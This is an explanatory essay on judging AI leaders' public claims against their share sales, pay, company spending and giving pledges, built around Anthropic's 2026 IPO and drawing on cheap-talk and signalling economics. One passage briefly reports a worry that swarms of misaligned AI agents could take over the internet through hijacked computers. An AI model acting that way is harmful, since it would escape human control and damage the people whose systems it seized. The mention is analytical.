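# Reading AI leaders' public claims against their financial behavior

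## What is being compared, and the terms needed

AI company leaders make public claims about their industry. They also make financial decisions, such as buying and selling shares, taking their pay in particular forms, committing their companies' money and promising to give away some of their own. Journalists, investors and policymakers often compare the claims with the decisions to work out what the leaders believe. Economists have studied related problems for decades, in theories of when to trust talk and studies of how executives trade their own companies' stock.

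Two events from autumn 2026 give a simple example of the comparison. On October 26 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude AI models, published the registration document for its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the public. The company warned investors in the document that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. On November 18 the company priced its shares at $83. In the pricing announcement, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that existing holders were selling 23,648,646 of them. The sellers were the seven co-founders, including Amodei, and each sold 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million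 Each Before Trading Opened* (2026).

Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, thought it seemed that the founders "saw the writing on the wall", though he added that nobody can determine their motives. It is just as easy to argue the opposite, since Amodei sold about 1.4% of his shares. CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each* (2026) gives the size of what each founder kept. To assess either reading, we need to know which of Amodei's beliefs is at issue. A sale can be evidence that the seller finds the shares expensive, but it is hardly evidence of whether the seller expects AI to end humanity.

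### Three kinds of claim

Some leaders say that the market is overpriced. A share is a unit of ownership in a company, and its price is what buyers will pay today for a slice of the company's future profits. Calling the market a bubble therefore means claiming that investors are paying more than those profits will justify. Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble* (2026) collects such remarks, which are often narrower than they sound. At an event on November 16, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that many suppliers of AI hardware were planning around the same few buyers, as Duprey (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors*. That is a worry about hardware suppliers, not an admission about OpenAI's own value. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had also lost about 29% of its market value over the previous month, so Altman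 was warning of a danger that investors had already begun to price in.

Other claims concern catastrophe, which can mean outcomes of very different severity. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* attributed to Amodei a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". That is a looser claim than the destruction of humanity, although the number matches the top of his other range. In an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, which is further still from extinction. The difference matters for finance because banks, courts and stock markets would still exist after a disaster of that size.

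The last kind of claim is that the technology will be hugely valuable. Amodei opens the same essay by saying he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. He then lists the dangers and argues that companies must improve their models more slowly.

A person can hold all of these views without contradiction. AI could cure diseases and still disappoint shareholders, if competition passes most of the gains to patients and customers, or if profits arrive later than investors expect. By Novaknown's figures, the market valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in late November, or about 40 times its sales over the past year. Someone could think that value far too high and still believe that AI is dangerous and the most important invention in history.

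### Four kinds of financial behavior

**Personal trades** are purchases and sales with the leader's own money. US law requires insiders, meaning a public company's directors, officers and owners of more than 10%, to report their trades in its stock. The word "insider" does not imply anything illegal. Insiders normally report a trade within two business days by filing a Form 4 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, filed one for the IPO sale. Chris Liddell, a director, also filed one, for buying 60,240 shares at $83 each, about $5 million in total.

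Trades like these bear on the claim about prices, because someone who thinks a stock is too expensive has a reason to sell it, and someone who buys at $83 presumably does not think it is worth $40. They reveal much less about belief in extinction. Amodei says the chance of extinction may be as high as 25%, but if it happens, his shares will be worthless, and so will any cash he got for them. If it does not happen, the shares' value will depend on Anthropic's profits. Selling gives no protection against extinction, so a believer and a skeptic have nearly the same reasons to hold or sell, although the believer might want to spend money sooner, which is a weak reason to sell a little. If one of Anthropic's own models caused a smaller disaster, however, the shares could collapse while cash kept its value, so a large sale would be some evidence that the seller feared such a disaster. The company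 warned in its registration document that no single insurer may have the capacity to cover an event of this kind.

A lock-up limits what a trade, or the absence of one, can reveal, because it is a period after a stock market listing in which existing holders may not sell. It customarily lasts 180 days, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day* (2026). Anthropic's lock-up runs up to 180 days for most holders and up to 365 for the founders, who can sell part of their stock at around the 180-day mark, as Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. A founder who still holds stock in December 2026 will still be locked up, so holding it then is not evidence of faith in the company.

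The other arrangement is a 10b5-1 plan, which schedules an insider's trades in writing and in advance, and offers a defense against charges of trading on secret information. In November 2026 Nvidia's general counsel sold $4.5 million of stock the day before the price fell 14%. *Nvidia's Top Lawyer Sold $4.5 Million of Nvidia Stock* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that he had signed such a plan six months earlier, which makes the timing less damning than it looks.

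**Pay** matters because technology companies give so much of it in stock. An option is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed now, so it pays off only if the share price rises above that level. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to deliver shares once the employee meets certain conditions, usually staying in the job, and it is worth something even if the share price falls. The sums can be very large. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) gives a reported $232 billion for about 5,300 Anthropic employees, an average of about $44 million each, though companies usually distribute stock unevenly.

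An engineer who turns down a higher cash salary elsewhere to take RSUs at an AI company is betting that the company's shares will hold their value. That bet is relevant to the claims about value and price, but hardly at all to those about catastrophe, because an engineer who fears AI and one who doesn't would want the same package if both expected the company to prosper. Stock pay also gives its holder a reason to want others to think well of the company, which is a reason to discount the holder's praise of it.

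**Company spending** is usually the largest in dollars. It includes capital commitments, which are contractual promises of future spending such as a data center lease or a chip order. It also includes operating costs, which can exceed revenue. In its latest quarter before the IPO, Anthropic took in about $17 billion and spent $17.5 billion. A company that keeps spending more than it takes in is acting as if it expects AI to bring in much more money later, so the spending bears on the claim about value.

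Company spending does much less to rebut the claim about price. When the offering closed on November 20, Anthropic (2026) reported 1,127,000,000 shares sold at $83, including the extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. Excluding the founders' shares, the company raised about $91.6 billion before fees. Executives who privately thought the stock overpriced would have had good reason to sell new shares and spend the proceeds, because the buyers would bear the loss. Most of the money also isn't the speaker's own. Some company spending bears on catastrophe instead. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. That gift would be odd for executives who thought the dangers imaginary, unless they expected the safeguards to hurt competitors more than Anthropic.

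**Gifts and pledges** are the hardest of the four to interpret. Anthropic's founders have each pledged 80% of their personal stakes to philanthropy, which the Associated Press valued at $112 billion at the IPO price. Amodei set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay, where his stated worry was "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). The pledge is evidence about how much the founders care about personal wealth and inequality, but not about whether $83 was a fair price.

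The pledge is also weaker than the headline figure suggests. The company described the pledges to investors as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force. Giving the stock away would not end the founders' control, either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company the founders jointly own holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A founder can give away 98% of the stock he or she held at the IPO and still have a say in how that share votes. A founder who plans to give everything away still benefits from a high share price, because it makes the gift larger.

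### Sincerity, truth and action

Arguments about AI leaders tend to treat three questions as one: whether the speaker is sincere, whether the claim is true, and whether the speaker will act on it. Any combination of answers is possible.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Some people called this calculated "fear marketing" weeks before an IPO. They were accusing him of insincerity, which doesn't change the odds of extinction, and he could be sincere and still be wrong. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, has given a range of 10% to 20%, and a hidden motive in Hubinger would not make Hinton's estimate any better or worse.

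Evidence about sincerity has to be about the speaker, and one useful kind is what the speaker said or did before having a financial stake in the claim. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, points out that he was working on AI's risks as early as 2016, years before Anthropic existed. This makes it harder to explain his concern as a sales technique invented for the IPO. It doesn't show whether the concern is justified, or rule out that he now states it in whatever way suits the company.

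Financial behavior can also be evidence of whether a claim is true, but only when the speaker knows something outsiders don't. Executives see orders, costs and cancellations before the market does, so their private opinions of the share price are informative. Nobody has comparable inside knowledge of whether humanity will survive the next decade. Staff at AI companies do see unreleased models and incidents the public hasn't heard about, but their share trades are a poor guide to what they saw.

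Whether a speaker will act is a separate question, because action depends on goals and a view of the alternatives as well as on belief. In his November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a new model, by at least six weeks. The LessWrong user StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but that a general halt would let authoritarian states build the technology first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the essay a step in the right direction but still argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how long safety will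 take and how China would respond to a pause. Someone who shared Amodei's views on those questions could fear catastrophe as much as Lifland does and still keep building.

### Inferring a belief from a choice

Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people want or believe from their choices instead of their statements. The method depends on people having had a choice. Holding stock under a lock-up is weak evidence of what the holder thinks, and a sale under a 10b5-1 plan shows, at most, what the seller thought on the day they signed the plan. Even a free choice usually has several possible explanations. A founder may sell because the price looks high, because nearly all of their very large fortune is in one company, or because they want to buy a house.

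The standard way to weigh such explanations is the likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. It enters a one-line formula, a form of Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the observer's odds before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however dramatic the evidence looks.

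For the founders' sale, the hypothesis is that they thought $83 was too high. The ratio is pushed above 1 by the fact that they did not have to sell, as existing shareholders sold nothing in the 2026 IPOs of SpaceX and the chipmaker Cerebras. Two facts pull it back toward 1. First, the stock fell below $83 only on November 24, and the company had disclosed on November 10 that the founders would sell, at an expected price of $70 to $78. Second, at $74, the middle of that range, the 3,378,378 shares come to almost exactly $250 million. The founders seem to have picked a round sum of cash and divided it by the expected price, as people do when they want a certain amount of money. Someone who wanted to get out of an overpriced stock would more likely have started from a fraction of the holding.

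Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer initially sees a 25% probability, or odds of 1 to 3, that the founders thought the price too high. If a sale like this one is 1.5 times as likely from founders who thought so as from founders who didn't, the odds rise to 1 to 2, or 33%. If each founder had been free to sell half of their stake and had done so, that sale might have been 10 times as likely from founders who thought the price too high, and the same observer would have ended at odds of 10 to 3, about 77%.

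## When statements that cost nothing can inform

The likelihood ratio applies to words as well as to share sales. If a chief executive would say "AI will transform the economy" whether or not they believed it, the ratio is 1 and the sentence is no evidence of belief. Many public remarks by AI leaders look like this at first because they are cheap talk, meaning statements that cost the speaker nothing, bind no one and cannot be checked directly. Even so, ignoring them and looking only at the money would go too far.

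Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* lists five reasons why a rational listener might believe someone who is openly trying to persuade them. One is that some messages are easier to send for people who have good news, which is the idea behind costly signals. The other four can apply even to statements that cost nothing. The speaker may share the listener's interests, offer evidence that the listener can check, have a reputation to protect, or have committed in advance to a way of reporting.

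### How far to believe a biased speaker

Crawford and Sobel built the standard model of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows something that a listener doesn't, such as how much a company's shares are worth, and sends a message about it. The listener then makes a decision that affects them both. The message affects what each of them gets only through that decision.

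The survey *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2017) sets out the usual textbook case. The truth, t, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The listener chooses a number a and loses (a − t)², so the listener's best choice is the truth. The speaker loses (a − t − b)², and so wants the listener to choose a number b above the truth. This gap between what the speaker wants and what is best for the listener is called the bias. Both people know b, but only the speaker knows t.

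If the bias b were 0.1 and the listener believed any number the sender named, a sender who saw 0.5 would say 0.6 and get what they wanted. A listener who expected this would subtract 0.1, the sender would then add more, and precise reports would soon stop being informative. The same happens with any bias above zero.

Vague reports can survive, however. Suppose the sender says only "low" or "high", and both people understand "low" to mean that the truth is below some cutoff x. The listener's best choice after "low" is the middle of that range, x/2, and after "high" it is (1 + x)/2. For neither word to tempt the wrong senders, someone whose truth is exactly x must not care which word they use. Their favorite decision, x + b, must therefore lie halfway between the listener's two choices:

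x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b

With a bias of b = 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, and the listener chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". A sender who sees 0.25 wants the listener to choose 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so the sender says "low". A sender who sees 0.35 wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, and says "high". Both messages are true, and no sender gains by lying. The listener's average squared error falls from 0.083 with no message to 0.031, so one vague word from a biased sender removes about 63% of the error.

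Finer reports need a smaller bias. Applying the same condition at every cutoff makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest interval has length L, then N intervals have a total length of NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which has to equal 1. Since L must be positive, a message with N intervals is possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

For b = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 with two intervals and 1.2 with three, so at most two are possible. For b = 0.05, up to three are possible, with cutoffs at about 0.13 and 0.47. For b = 0.25, the left side reaches 1 even with two intervals, so the sender can convey nothing at that bias or any larger one.

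This gives executives a reason other than evasion to be vague, since a loose word may be the most that a skeptical audience can believe. It also means that listeners should interpret a word by who uses it, not by its dictionary definition. Blume and colleagues point out that every sender in the top interval could announce that the truth is 1. Almost all of them would literally be lying, yet a listener who knew the habit would still learn that the truth was in the top interval. If every AI executive with a reasonably good outlook calls the technology "transformative", investors can learn from the word only that the outlook isn't poor.

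The model always has another equilibrium, called babbling, in which the listener ignores everything the sender says. A sender whose words have no effect has no reason to make them true, and if they don't track the truth, the listener is right to ignore them. This can happen even when the two people want the same thing. An investor who treats all executive interviews as noise is therefore not irrational. Crawford and Sobel thought people would more likely settle on the most informative equilibrium, because in cases like the one above it leaves both sides better off on average.

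### Statements against interest

In the example with b = 0.1, "low" is much more informative than "high". With no message, the listener would choose 0.5. "High" raises that choice by 0.15, and "low" reduces it by 0.35. The sender wants a high choice, so "low" is an admission, and the listener is right to respond to it more than twice as strongly as to "high". This is the everyday rule of giving extra weight to what a speaker would rather not say.

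*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) offers a related test, in which the sender argues that the listener should believe a claim because the sender would gain from being believed if it is true but not if it is false. An executive who said their own company's shares were overpriced while raising money would come close to passing, because it's hard to see why anyone would say that falsely.

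Few real remarks plainly cut against the speaker's interests. Sam Altman, for example, warned about hardware suppliers that depend on the same few customers. He runs OpenAI, one of the biggest of those customers, and a glut of hardware would lower its costs while hurting the suppliers. Even a warning about the whole AI market could help a well-funded company if it discouraged investors from backing weaker rivals.

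Warnings of catastrophe divide observers for the same reason. The people who accused Evan Hubinger of "fear marketing" assumed that alarm is good for business, which gives an Anthropic employee a reason to overstate the danger. Someone who thinks alarm brings lawsuits, strict rules and nervous customers will regard the same warning as an admission against the company's interest. The two camps disagree about the sign of b, that is, whether the speaker has a reason to overstate or understate the danger.

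### Investors, regulators and recruits listening at once

An executive usually speaks to several audiences, who may want to hear different things. Farrell and Gibbons studied the simplest version, in which a sender knows which of two situations is true and two listeners each choose between two actions. Each listener wants the action that fits the true situation. Let v₁ be the sender's gain in situation 1 if the first listener chooses the fitting action instead of the other, and v₂ the same for situation 2. Let w₁ and w₂ be the corresponding gains from the second listener. Any of these gains can be negative.

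In private, the sender can be credible with the first listener only if v₁ and v₂ are both positive, and with the second only if w₁ and w₂ are. In public, only the sums v₁ + w₁ and v₂ + w₂ need to be at least zero, so a sender whom neither listener could believe in private may be believable in public. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. Their example is a company that wants bond raters to think its profits are high and its labor union to think they are low. The company would predictably exaggerate to either audience in private, but a public lie that pleased one would hurt the company with the other.

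Opposing pressures from investors and regulators do not by themselves make an AI company's public claims honest. In an invented example, a company with strong technology gains 5 by convincing investors of this and loses 3 by convincing regulators, who impose stricter rules. A company with weak technology loses 2 from investors by admitting it and saves 3 in regulation. Honesty leaves the strong company 2 better off and the weak company 1 better off, so both tell the truth. But if investors' belief were worth only 2 to the strong company, honesty would leave it 1 worse off, and it would prefer to pass for weak. Public honesty works here only if investors' money is worth more to a company with strong technology than to one without it. That is plausible, since a company with a good product can make better use of extra money, but it is an assumption.

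A second audience can also prevent honest communication, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. A company might be frank with investors in private but conceal the truth in public because a potential competitor is listening. Foster (2020), in *Strategic Symbolic Politics*, applies similar reasoning to politicians' symbolic gestures, such as campaign statements and some executive orders. Such a gesture can be credible because it offends someone. As an example, Foster opens with Franklin Roosevelt's request that voters judge him by the enemies he had made.

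For an AI executive the pulls depend on the claim:

- **Investors** reward large claims about future profits and punish talk of liability, strict rules or overpriced shares. A warning of catastrophe affects them in two ways, because it suggests lawsuits but also advertises how powerful the product is.
- **Regulators** pull an executive who wants light rules toward reassurance. They pull an executive who expects rules to burden rivals more toward alarm.
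- **Recruits** who worry about AI want to hear that their future bosses take the danger seriously. Recruits who will take much of their pay in stock want to hear that the company will be worth a fortune, and neither group wants to hear that its shares cost too much.

Investors and recruits both reward leaders for exaggerating AI's value, and regulators give them only a weak reason not to, so an observer should discount these claims heavily. Leaders have a stronger reason not to exaggerate the risk of catastrophe, because investors dislike lawsuits and strict rules. An executive who wants rules that hurt competitors still has good reason to exaggerate the danger in a private meeting with regulators. The same warning is more believable in public, where investors also hear it, unless they mostly take it as a boast.

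People respond to a second audience, at least in part. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) tested the two-audience model on 48 Princeton students, who played games with one listener and games with two. Senders behaved as predicted in all ten comparisons between the two kinds of game, becoming more or less truthful when the model predicted that a second listener would matter and staying the same when it didn't. Listeners behaved as predicted in eight. They tended to focus on their own relationship with the sender and partly ignore the other listener, though they improved with practice. An investor who made that mistake would judge a warning about AI only by what the executive wants from investors, and forget that Congress can hear it too.

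### Track records and claims that outsiders can check

Statements that cost nothing can also inform when the speaker and listener deal with each other repeatedly. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considers a listener who doesn't know whether the speaker is a friend or has opposed interests. Accurate statements build trust, so even an opponent has a reason to tell the truth for a while. The opponent does best to lie when the stakes are high enough to justify losing that trust, a move Sobel calls cashing in.

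A track record is therefore most useful for claims that can be checked often, such as forecasts of revenue or of a new model's abilities. Observers can compare Dario Amodei's worry about a swarm of AI agents with events by September 2027, but he wrote only that a swarm might be able to take over the internet, so the claim will be hard to prove wrong. His estimate of the chance of extinction is harder still to check, because humanity would probably survive even if the estimate were right.

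A good reputation brings in the most money at a stock market listing, so that is an obvious time to exploit it. A spotless record should therefore reassure buyers a little less than usual in those weeks. But the lock-up makes Anthropic's founders wait months before they can sell more shares, so they will need investors' trust again.

Some statements are not cheap talk because outsiders can check them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with an approach that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each began in 1981, in which people may withhold information but cannot lie. Silence is then informative. Suppose ten AI companies have safety scores from 1 to 10, one company at each score, and anyone can verify a published score. If none published, the public would assume the average, 5.5, so the companies with 6 or more would gain by publishing. The public would then assume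 the silent companies averaged 3, so those with 4 and 5 would publish. The company with 3 would publish next, then the one with 2, until only the company with 1 was silent and the public could infer its score.

The argument requires the public to know that the company has a score and that publishing it would cost nothing. Real companies have other reasons for silence, such as keeping test details from competitors or hackers. Still, the basic effect appears in experiments. Frechette (2017) reported that senders conveyed more, and listeners responded more, when the rules made the information verifiable. An observer can therefore learn something when a company stops publishing a sales figure. An executive who declines to give a probability of extinction reveals much less, because nobody could have verified the number.

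### How people behave in the laboratory

It is hard to test any of this outside a laboratory, because nobody can observe what a speaker privately knows. Cai and Wang avoided this problem by running an experiment in which they controlled what the speaker knew (*Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, 2003; published in 2006 as *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*). In each round, a computer showed only the speaker one of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The speaker sent the listener a message about it, and the listener then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. Listeners earned most by matching the secret number, and speakers earned most when the listener's choice was higher than it by an amount d, which everyone knew. The players were mostly undergraduates at UCLA, and no two were paired more than once in a session.

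The researchers measured information by correlation, where 1 means two numbers move together perfectly and 0 means knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The predictions are for the most informative equilibrium.

| Gap d | Secret and message, predicted | Secret and message, actual | Secret and choice, predicted | Secret and choice, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
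| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Crawford and Sobel's main idea holds up well, as messages became less informative with each increase in d, the conflict of interest between sender and receiver. But senders revealed more than the theory predicts whenever the conflict was substantial. At d = 4, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information, yet the actual messages were still informative.

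The listeners did not benefit from this extra honesty. At d = 4 they earned 65.84 points on average, but could have expected 71.59 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. They trusted the messages too much, and the senders gained from it, earning 36.89 points against a predicted 29.46. *A Laboratory Test of the No-Policy-Bias Implication of the Crawford-Sobel Game* returns to the same experiment and similarly finds that senders shifted the listeners' average choice in every version, which they cannot do in equilibrium. Cai and Wang also found no clear sign of learning in a session of 31 rounds.

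Later experiments found the same excess of honesty. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, ran a similar game with 118 people at National Taiwan University. They classified 12% to 14% of senders as simply truthful. Another 39% named the number they wanted the listener to choose, as if they expected to be believed. When Hsieh and Wang cut the possible secrets from five to three, the second group fell to 25% and more senders thought a step further ahead.

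Messages in these games can also inform listeners when senders write freely, which is less artificial than choosing a number. In *Numeric vs. Natural Language Messages in Experimental Cheap Talk Games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) let some of their 74 participants type freely, while others could only pick a number on a slider. They expected free text to reduce the excess honesty, but the correlation between the secret and the listener's choice was higher with text (0.64) than with numbers (0.47). Text also raised earnings, mostly for senders.

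How far this applies to chief executives depends on why people are too honest. Lafky, Lai and Lim distinguish explanations based on preferences, such as a dislike of lying, from those based on limited strategic thinking. If a dislike of lying is the main cause, executives may share it, and their statements deserve some credit even when they cost nothing to make. If the cause is that students think only a step or two ahead, a chief executive with a communications staff and years of practice will probably reveal less. Listeners can also trust too much or too little. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) cites experiments in which people gave biased messages too much weight and others in which people discounted information too strongly.

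### When the listener has the bias wrong

In all of these games, the listener knows the size and direction of the speaker's bias. Observers of AI leaders have to guess them, and a wrong guess can do more harm than ignoring the speaker.

Suppose a scale from 0 to 1 measures how dangerous AI is, and a listener thinks an executive wants to play the danger down by 0.1. With the direction of the bias reversed, the earlier formula gives a cutoff of 0.7, so the listener treats "very dangerous" as a reluctant admission and chooses 0.85. If the executive actually gains from alarm and wants the listener to be 0.1 too high, the executive says "very dangerous" whenever the truth is above 0.5. The truth then averages 0.75, so the listener's choice is 0.1 too high on average, as the executive wanted. A listener can also misjudge the size of the bias. If the listener assumes an upward bias of 0.1 and the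 real one is 0.3, the executive says "high" whenever the truth is above 0.1. The word then conveys almost nothing, but the listener still raises their choice to 0.65.

An executive's pay and shareholdings give some idea of their bias when they talk about share prices. Their bias when they talk about catastrophe is harder to determine, because it depends on how customers, regulators and voters will react to a warning.

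A listener can learn more by comparing speakers with different biases. Blume and colleagues describe models in which a listener consults two such experts. In the simplest model, the listener punishes disagreement, which can make honesty the best policy for both experts. When there are several related questions, each expert will generally have some question on which their interests match the listener's. A campaigner for strict AI laws has a reason to overstate the danger, and an executive who wants light rules has a reason to understate it. If both give similar estimates, neither one's bias easily explains the agreement.

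Blume and colleagues also describe a model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani in which the penalty for lying grows with the size of the lie. Senders still exaggerate, but only up to the point where the penalty for a bigger lie would outweigh the gain, so a listener who takes their words literally is misled. A listener who knows the penalty and the sender's bias can subtract the exaggeration and recover the exact truth, which is impossible when lying carries no penalty.

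## When an action is costly enough to be believed

When a speaker's interests conflict sharply with the listener's and the two will never meet again, the listener learns nothing from the speaker's words but can still learn something from the speaker's actions. A costly signal is an action that is informative because it would cost more for someone who lacked the belief or trait it displays. This difference in cost matters much more than the size of the cost.

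### Job applicants and diplomas

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined employers who cannot tell good workers from poor ones when they hire. A poor worker is worth 1 to the employer and a good worker 2. Anyone can buy education, which in this example teaches nothing useful, but y units of it cost a poor worker y in money and effort and a good worker only y/2.

Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. A poor worker who meets the requirement ends up with 2 − y*, so poor workers don't study if y* is above 1. A good worker ends up with 2 − y*/2, so good workers study if y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. At 1.5, a good worker nets 1.25 by studying, while a poor worker would net only 0.5, less than the wage of 1 without studying.

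If education became ten times as expensive for everybody, the requirements that separate good workers from the rest would fall to between 0.1 and 0.2 units, and good workers would spend the same amount as before. If education costs both groups the same, no requirement can separate them, however high the price. A signal works when being believed is worth more than the act costs an honest sender, which may be almost nothing, and less than it costs a pretender.

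The signal fails when both groups find it worth sending. Suppose half the workers are less productive and the diploma requires only 0.4 units of education. Everyone studies, so the diploma no longer helps employers tell workers apart. Once employers learn that graduates are only average, they cut graduates' pay to 1.5. The less productive workers keep studying because they net 1.1 with the diploma and would earn only 1 without it.

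Signaling can also fail because sincere people would lose too much by sending the signal. Suppose education comes only in amounts of one or three units. Low-ability workers can match one unit, and three units cost high-ability workers more than they gain, so neither group studies. Similarly, an executive who sincerely fears AI may stay in the job because they would lose more by resigning than they would gain by being believed. Staying is therefore weaker evidence of disbelief than it looks.

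Two AI leaders with different beliefs usually pay the same amount for the same action but expect different returns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can spend $100 million on safeguards. A leader who thinks the danger is real expects them to prevent $80 million of losses from accidents, for a net cost of $20 million. A leader who thinks the danger is imaginary expects a net cost of the full $100 million. If a reputation for caution brings in $50 million of extra business, only the worried leader pays, so an observer can learn something about the leader's beliefs from the spending. If the reputation is worth $150 million, both pay. If the safeguards cost $1 billion and the reputation were worth $1.5 billion, both would still pay, and an observer would learn nothing from the larger sum.

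### Founders who keep their shares

Leland and Pyle (1977), in *Informational Asymmetries, Financial Structure, and Financial Intermediation*, applied this reasoning to founders who sell shares in a project whose prospects only they know. Having a fortune in one company is risky, so founders who could prove their project's worth would sell their shares and spread the money over many investments. Investors can therefore take a large retained stake as a sign of confidence.

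Leaving out interest, the value V that investors put on the project in their main example is

V = K + bZ × [−ln(1 − α) − α]

Here K is the project's setup cost, α is the fraction the founder keeps, b measures how much the founder dislikes risk, and Z is the risk specific to the project. If K and bZ are both $100 million, investors value the project at $100 million if the founder keeps nothing, $102.3 million if the founder keeps 20%, and $119.3 million if the founder keeps half.

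A founder with a weak project would end up worse off by keeping half to get the higher price, once the risk of holding the shares is counted as a cost. With these numbers, that cost is $50α² million, or $12.5 million for a half stake and $2 million for 20%. A founder whose project is worth $119.3 million keeps half and comes out $6.8 million ahead after the risk and the $100 million setup cost. A founder whose project is worth $102.3 million comes out $0.3 million ahead by honestly keeping 20%, but loses $1.7 million by keeping half. Both would bear the same risk on a half stake, but the weaker founder's half would be worth only $51.2 million, while it would sell for $59.7 million at the inflated price.

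In the model, a company sells for less when its founder keeps less, but founders' stakes also vary for reasons unrelated to confidence. The founder of the $119.3 million project keeps about 38% instead of half if the project is twice as risky or the founder dislikes risk twice as much. Investors in the model know the project's risk and the founder's caution, so they can allow for them. Outsiders looking at an AI company have to guess both, and a founder in a very risky industry may sell a lot without thinking any less of the company.

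In the model, buyers also see the founder's stake before they pay, so the price reflects it. Anthropic disclosed its founders' planned sales eight days before it priced the shares, which let buyers take those sales into account too.

The founders each kept about $20 billion of stock, and by this logic those retained stakes are more informative than the sales. But a retained stake is convincing only if the risk of holding it hurts. Someone with $280 million in cash will live comfortably whatever happens to the $20 billion, and the founders have pledged to give most of that away. The founder in Leland and Pyle's model also sells only once, whereas a real founder can keep shares at the listing and sell them a few months later. A long lock-up prevents such sales for a while, so agreeing to one is some evidence of confidence, provided the founder had a say in its terms.

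### Sunk costs and tied hands

Governments have a similar problem when they want a rival to believe they would fight. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to be convincing. Leaders can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilize troops. They can also tie their hands, usually with a public threat that would anger voters at home if they backed down. The political scientist Dan Reiter traces the second idea to the economist Thomas Schelling, who proposed that states make commitments believable by making them impossible or far too costly to break.

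Tied hands are an extreme case of Spence's gap in costs, because a leader who keeps the promise may lose nothing. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. On average they do better by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders don't always fit the model.

One reason may be that many acts do both things at once. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilizing troops costs money and also improves the odds of winning a war. When he put both effects in one model, bluffing became possible. Similarly, a data center costs a lot of money but also strengthens the company that builds it, whatever its leaders privately think of their public forecasts.

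A promise also constrains a company only as long as breaking it hurts. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its safety policy, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026). The new version in effect lets the company release models it has classified as dangerous if competitors have already released comparably risky ones. A spokeswoman blamed a political climate that favored competitiveness and growth over safety. Investors still bought the company's shares nine months later, so the financial penalty seems to have been small.

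### Four kinds of cost, and a dispute at OpenAI

Sunk costs and tied hands differ in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether its size depends on the sender's later behavior. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that these two differences allow four combinations, and named the other two installment costs and reducible costs. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied these four categories to AI in its October 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*.

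| Type | When the sender pays | Effect of keeping the promise | AI examples from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
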